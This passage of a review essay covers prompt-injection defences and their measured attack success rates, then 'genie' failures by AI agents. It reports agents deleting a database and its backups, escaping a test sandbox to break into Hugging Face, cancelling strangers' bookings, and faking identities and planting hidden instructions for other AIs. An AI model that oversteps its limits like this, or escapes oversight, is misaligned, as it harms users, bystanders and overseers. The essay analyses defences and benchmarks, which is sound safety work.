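The loss can be much larger on some tasks. Garby and Gordon (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own design, which also tracks where data came from, did about as well with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Some of CaMeL's loss may therefore come from its particular design rather than from separating the models.

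CaMeL also has gaps that its designers acknowledge or that follow from its assumptions. It can leak information through side channels. For example, if a program sends a message only when a private figure is above a certain level, sending the message reveals something about the figure, whatever the message says. It also treats the user's words as trusted, so a stranger's text gains the user's authority when the user pastes it in.

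CaMeL uses one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the simplest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results, so the results can't mislead it. This is close to the restaurant agent that Schneier and Raghavan recommend, except that code enforces the limits.

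Another pattern suits the invoice agent. Suppose the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounting department. A separate model examines each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Code collects the files marked yes, and another model sends them. A malicious file could be wrongly marked as an invoice, which could happen with a forged invoice anyway, but it can't make the agent send other files to a stranger. According to the paper, a general-purpose agent probably can't offer such guarantees with current models.

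### Whether separate models double the risk

The October essay dismissed separate models because they double the attack surface, the number of places an attacker can target. That objection is fair when the second model serves as a guard, since an attacker can fool both models, as happened with the filters. It is weak against CaMeL, because an attacker who fools the quarantined model controls only a model that has no tools.

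*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026) gives some idea of how much this division helps. It starts from 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When the researchers divided the work between agents with different tools, 0.31 percent of the attacks succeeded, or about two. When they passed data between the agents in a strict format but didn't divide the tools, 14.18 percent succeeded. With both measures, none did. But the reported figures don't show what an attacker could do by adapting the attacks to the new design.

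Narisetty and colleagues also complain that designers have tested this whole class of designs, including CaMeL, mostly on fixed attacks. The 12 broken defences had looked strong because they were tested the same way. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks every tool call against rules about what the task requires. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6 percent. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because they used only one handmade type of attack and a small model.

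The October essay was wrong to dismiss separate models as a group, but CaMeL's limitations support the essay's broader point about trade-offs. For example, a user might tell an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email asks. The privileged model can't write the program in advance, because the plan depends on text it must not read. Either the agent refuses, or the user lets the landlord's email determine some of the agent's actions. How much a designer gives up depends on the work. The loss is small across AgentDojo as a whole but large on its banking tasks.

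### The case for training and filters

Developers of general-purpose agents can argue that they don't need a guarantee, only a risk low enough for the job. They also have better training methods than those in the 2025 study. Nasr and colleagues noted that in image recognition, training made models robust only when developers searched for new attacks during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a step in that direction. OpenAI used self-play to train a model to attack other models, then used that model to find weaknesses so the company could fix them before wider release.

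Measured failure rates have become low. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. It failed against 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in an email, web page or other material. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October the newer GPT-6 Sol failed against 0.01 percent of direct attacks and 2.87 percent of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the ones that threaten the invoice agent.

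Anthropic's reported success rates for prompt injection vary with the task. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the June system card (the safety report a developer issues with a model), reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 percent against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Controlling a computer through its screen has been much riskier. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8 percent succeeded at the first attempt in a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

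The evidence on Google's newest generation of models comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells security. Its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, based on long business tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resisted the attacks in every other known benchmark, but not the harder ones written for *FrontierBreach*.

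A low attack success rate protects a user less when attackers can try many times. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, against which attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had been independent, with the same chance of success, a hundred would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time. Some situations therefore seem to resist repeated attack, which is a point in favour of training, but attacks succeeded in most of them within a hundred attempts.

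An attacker can also send one message to many agents. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a real breach. But if GPT-6 Sol's rate for indirect attacks held outside the tests, an email that reached a million agents would succeed against nearly 29,000. That may be tolerable if the agents only summarise the news, but not if they can make payments.

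The companies don't claim to have solved the problem. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Willison wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was putting "a great deal of faith" in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, to protect users from these attacks, and linked to a report of someone breaking it.

In December 2025, a month before the drive-through essay, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. Like the October essay, it traces prompt injection to the lack of any inherent distinction between data and instructions. David C called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with powers of its own that an outsider can always trick into misusing them.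 He thinks there is a good chance that programmers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

The NCSC still offers practical advice, which includes measures from both sides of the dispute. David C accepts that marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, and he recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. But he puts more weight on safeguards in ordinary code, citing CaMeL and the design patterns, and warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that had just read a stranger's invoice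 could not pay it without separate approval, because the stranger has no right to make payments from the user's account.

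## April to September 2026: limiting and measuring what agents do without an attacker

Schneier and Raghavan also recommend limits on privilege in their next essay, although its subject is AI that attacks ordinary software. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. It released the model only to a limited number of companies. In response, Schneier and Raghavan wrote *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* for *IEEE Spectrum*, calling Mythos "a real but incremental step". That looks right, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable in capability, according to a May article in Schneier's archive of *Essays* (2026).

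### Software that owners can and cannot patch

Schneier and Raghavan sort systems by whether their owners can patch them and whether anyone can verify that a suspected flaw is real. Phones, browsers and the big internet services are easy to patch, and their flaws are easy to verify. Flaws in fridges, thermostats and industrial controllers are easy to find and confirm, but owners rarely update these devices and sometimes can't. Flaws in large cloud platforms are hard to verify because thousands of services run in parallel, and a flaw visible in the code may be very difficult to reproduce in practice.

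They recommend a different protection for each class. Defensive AI agents should continuously test software that developers can patch, trying attacks against a real installation until they have weeded out false alarms and confirmed the fixes. Equipment that nobody can patch should sit behind a restrictive firewall that is itself constantly updated. Interconnected systems should be traceable, so that engineers can follow what each part did, and each part should have only the access it needs. The authors call these ideas "bog-standard".

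They expect the defence to gain the advantage "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. They offer no figures for this, and a reader of Schneier on Security raised a good objection. Suppose a program has many flaws, and attacker and defender each find a random 1 percent. The defender will then have fixed only about 1 percent of the flaws that the attacker finds. The forecast holds only if defenders find mostly the same flaws as attackers, and find them first. That is plausible for code that a company checks with the best models before release, but much less plausible for the software in a ten-year-old lamppost controller.

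Least privilege also protects against an agent's own bad decisions, a benefit that became important in the essays that followed. An agent without access to the backups can't delete them, whether or not a criminal misled it.

### What a request leaves out

In July, Schneier and Raghavan turned to harm that involves no attacker. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* starts from the fact that nobody can state a request completely. A person who asks a friend for coffee doesn't add that the friend shouldn't bring raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup. The two borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. People usually avoid such answers because they share a situation and a culture with the speaker, and because they can ask when they are unsure.

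Bad guesses by voice assistants such as Siri were only annoying, but the authors think modern harnesses have made bad guesses dangerous. Simon Willison asked Anthropic's model Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and started a web server to take measurements. It also found the bug, so this kind of initiative isn't a failure in itself.

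They call the failures "genie behavior" and distinguish two types, which can both occur in a single task. A Dionysus failure, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, produces a result that matches the literal request but isn't what the user wanted. For example, an agent asked to deal with spam calls might change the user's phone number. A golem failure, named after the clay guardian of Prague, produces the right result by harmful means. For example, an agent asked for a concert ticket might pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out of the queue.

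Plain mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, don't count. Neither does prompt injection, since here the user and the agent are trying to cooperate. Excluding prompt injection separates this problem from the one in the October 2025 essay. But the genie coefficient is a step towards measuring the semantic integrity that the essay called for, although the authors don't make the connection.

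### The incidents of 2026

*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), published by *Lawfare* in September, opens with three real cases. In one, from April, an agent on a routine task ran into a problem, tried to fix it and deleted a company's database with all its backups. The article doesn't name the company, but it was probably PocketOS. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a coding agent that erased PocketOS's production database and backup during a migration.

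The July case was much larger. According to Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, which *The Guardian* published on 28 July, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the safety filters and confined the model to an isolated environment. The model broke out, inferred that the answers were on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and used stolen credentials and unknown flaws to get in. It ran thousands of actions there over a weekend. (Schneier's own article in *Foreign Policy* two days later has two models breaking out, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol.)

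Schneier and Raghavan stress that filters couldn't have caught a bad instruction, because "the instructions were fine". They are right about the target, since nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had asked the model to hack and had removed the safeguards against hacking, so the breach is poor evidence of what an agent would do when booking a flight.

The gym case is closer to everyday use. *AIs as Modern Genies* says that an agent booked someone into a full class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The Australian report that Schneier quoted in August, in *Entries Tagged “AI”*, describes a smaller incident. Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked his agent only whether it could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone's reservation, tested this on the person in first place, and reported that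 Andrew was now third.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that AI agents took against real people or organisations during a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In late July, the institute gave the challenge to seven models, for 122 runs in all, with the developers' misuse filters off and with internet access. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs.

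Most of the 19 belong to a single effort, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which may have encouraged the misbehavior. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

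Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and concluded that the models had broken no rules and had only found loopholes. AISI confirms that it hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering. But GitHub, which hosts the project, said that some of the actions violated its terms of service, so the loophole was only in the user's instructions. One agent also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up. This shows that one agent's shortcut can be an attack on somebody else's agent, even though genie behaviour and prompt injection are separate failures for a single agent's user.

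AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 doesn't apply to other settings. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three break-ins at outside organisations, according to a press report that a reader posted under Schneier and Raghavan's *Guardian* essay. AISI counted a wider range of actions, on one hard task, with few restraints.

### How the benchmark would work

Each task in the proposed test would center on a shortcut that satisfies the words of the request but that a reasonable person would reject. The same request could also appear in several contexts, each with a different reasonable response. The agent would work in an isolated copy of a real system, with real tools that it could misuse. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Coding, law, medicine and finance would need separate tests.

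For scoring, Schneier and Raghavan want testers to:

- report Dionysus and golem failures both separately and together;
- judge an agent by its worst behaviour;
- run the same model in harnesses that give it more or less freedom;
- weight each failure by the harm it would cause;
- measure completed work too, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking endless questions.

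They give no formula. The example below uses invented figures. It has 100 tasks and assigns 1 point to a wrong but harmless result and 100 to a seriously harmful shortcut.

| Agent | Acceptable | Dionysus failures (1 point) | Golem failures (100 points) | Not done | Tasks with a failure | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| B | 88 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2% | 2.0 |
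| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0% | 0 |

B is five times better than A by a simple count, but twenty times worse when the weights are applied. C has a perfect score on both measures but is useless, so the score has to be reported alongside the completed work. If B took its two harmful shortcuts in only one run out of ten, averaging the runs would cut its score to 0.2, while scoring the worst run would leave it at 2.0.

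Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the weights. They would tie if the penalty for a harmful shortcut were 5 points, and B would rank higher if it were smaller. A single coefficient would not show the choice of weights, so testers would do better to publish the separate counts as well.

Such a test is also dangerous to run. A regular reader of Schneier's blog objected that a safe, walled-off copy is mostly impractical, citing the Hugging Face breach, which began in an environment that OpenAI thought was closed. AISI has since decided to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. Schneier and Raghavan want some tasks that can't be, because those tempt an agent to cheat. Both positions make sense, but a laboratory that deliberately sets such tasks needs isolation that holds when the agent attacks it.

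### Whether nobody had measured this

The July essay begins by saying that no major benchmark measures whether AI does what the user means. It later mentions tests for reward hacking in coding agents, for erratic customer-service agents and for agents that use forbidden tools under pressure. It argues that nothing connects this work and that ordinary agents that satisfy a request in the wrong way remain "unbenchmarked".

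That claim was too strong even in July. In February, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, had tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the tasks. They kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the result doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

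Qu and colleagues measured something close to golem failures in May. In 500 scenarios, they gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords, and recorded whether the agents went beyond the job. The same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in the OpenHands harness and 27.7 percent in Claude Code. This strongly supports Schneier and Raghavan's view that genie behaviour is a property of the model and harness together. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to the agent, found overstepping on about one in five harmless tasks.

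More tests appeared in the autumn. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares success and harm most directly. Leading coding agents completed 95 percent of its 150 tasks, but only 37 percent without causing the harm that each task tests for. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the source file. The team chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so the 37 percent doesn't measure how often agents avoid harm in ordinary work.

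In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models doing office work made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and in 38.8 percent of runs where the request was ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan when there are two such emails. The models often picked one and sent it, although their instructions told them to ask. Two other benchmarks test for harm to bystanders. *ClashBench* (2026) checks whether an agent succeeded by interfering with other useful work on the same machine, and *SEAM* (2026) uses everyday hazards, such as allergies, that a careful human assistant would notice.

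There is still no single harm-weighted score that covers both types of failure across several professions. The name has spread a little, and Ministry of Testing has a *Genie Coefficient* entry in a glossary for software testers, but no benchmark seems to have adopted it as of December 2026.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Schneier and Raghavan borrow the "reasonable person" standard from law and write that applying it takes human judgment. In September they compared applying the standard to a jury's work. They also concede that people of different ages or cultures misunderstand each other more often, which makes it hard to choose the jury.

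Researchers have handled this in several ways. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review each scenario and kept it only if everyone agreed that users would share the expectation. This makes the scoring fair, but it removes the disputed cases, where an agent most needs judgment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* fixes in advance which changes the user has authorised, and offers this boundary as a default that others can inspect and replace. Qu and colleagues also used fixed rules, then had a person re-judge 50 runs. Agreement between the rules and the person was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single faulty rule caused all the false alarms.

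Using a model as the judge takes fewer resources. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to classify answers by the common-law standard of a reasonable person. This method scales easily, but a model that misses the unstated point of a request when acting on it may also miss it when judging.

The hidden rules have to be ones that a sensible person could infer. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses over 20,160 runs. When the task spelled out every restriction, the agents complied in 98.7 percent of runs. When the researchers left out the relevant restrictions but still graded the agents on them, compliance fell to 4.7 percent, while the agents still finished 77.5 percent of the tasks. A human contractor might have broken some of the missing rules too, so the low figure mixes poor judgment with missing information.

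### Whether measuring changes behaviour

In *The Guardian*, Schneier and Raghavan predict that agents will improve once there is a score to compete on, as they have at resisting prompt injection. That comparison is only partly encouraging, because attackers still get through. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, but don't explain how their own measure would avoid this problem. If a company trains its agent on the published traps, the agent may learn to recognise traps.

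Qu and colleagues found that a test's prompt can hide an agent's tendency to overstep. On 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt listed what the user had agreed to. Without that passage, it overstepped in 17.1 percent of cases. A benchmark that tells the agent what is allowed therefore tests whether it can follow a list. The gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader set of scenarios that varied many other details.

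Users can't list every exception, but the high compliance in *AM-Bench* suggests that listing the important ones works. Waiting for the agent to ask works less well. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering every question the agents asked about missing restrictions would have raised success only from zero to 3.2 percent, because the agents seldom asked.

Harness makers can act without waiting for a perfect score. OpenHands, which pauses to ask whether it should continue, had overstepping rates between 0.2 and 4.5 percent across three models. Its agents completed about as many tasks as those in the other harnesses, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. Schneier and Raghavan's most practical policy idea is to use the tests to find which limits in a harness keep a model under control, and then require those limits.

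### Who is responsible

Schneier and Raghavan's legal proposal, which draws on *mens rea*, the guilty intention that criminal law usually requires, is less developed. A user would be responsible for the plain intent of a request, but if the system acted against the request's reasonable meaning, the misbehaviour would be "the AI’s misbehavior, not the user’s". An AI system can't pay damages, though, and they don't say whether the model's developer, the maker of the harness or the business that deployed the agent should pay instead. In June Schneier and another co-author had welcomed a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. But Google controlled the whole product, while an agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and the user's own settings.

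Readers objected from both sides. One compared the user to a builder who chooses steel with a known failure rate and can't plead good intentions when the bridge falls. Another imagined a million people giving their computers instructions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a break-in. None of them has a guilty mind, and the one whose agent does the damage may have no money, so this reader suggested compulsory insurance. Insurance would address a gap in the essays, since a rule that only clears the user would leave the victim uncompensated.

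*AIs as Modern Genies* contains no specific rule either. In it, Raghavan and Schneier argue that laws, unions, standards, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier machines, usually after preventable damage. They say people can have a view on AI without understanding the technology, just as they can have a view on drug prices without understanding molecular biology.

As of mid-November, it was their most recent joint essay in Schneier's *Latest Essays* (2026). On 9 November Schneier alone published a related piece, adapted from an August talk. He extends the argument to AI systems that exploit loopholes in tax law and other rules outside computing, and traces that idea to his own writing from 2021.
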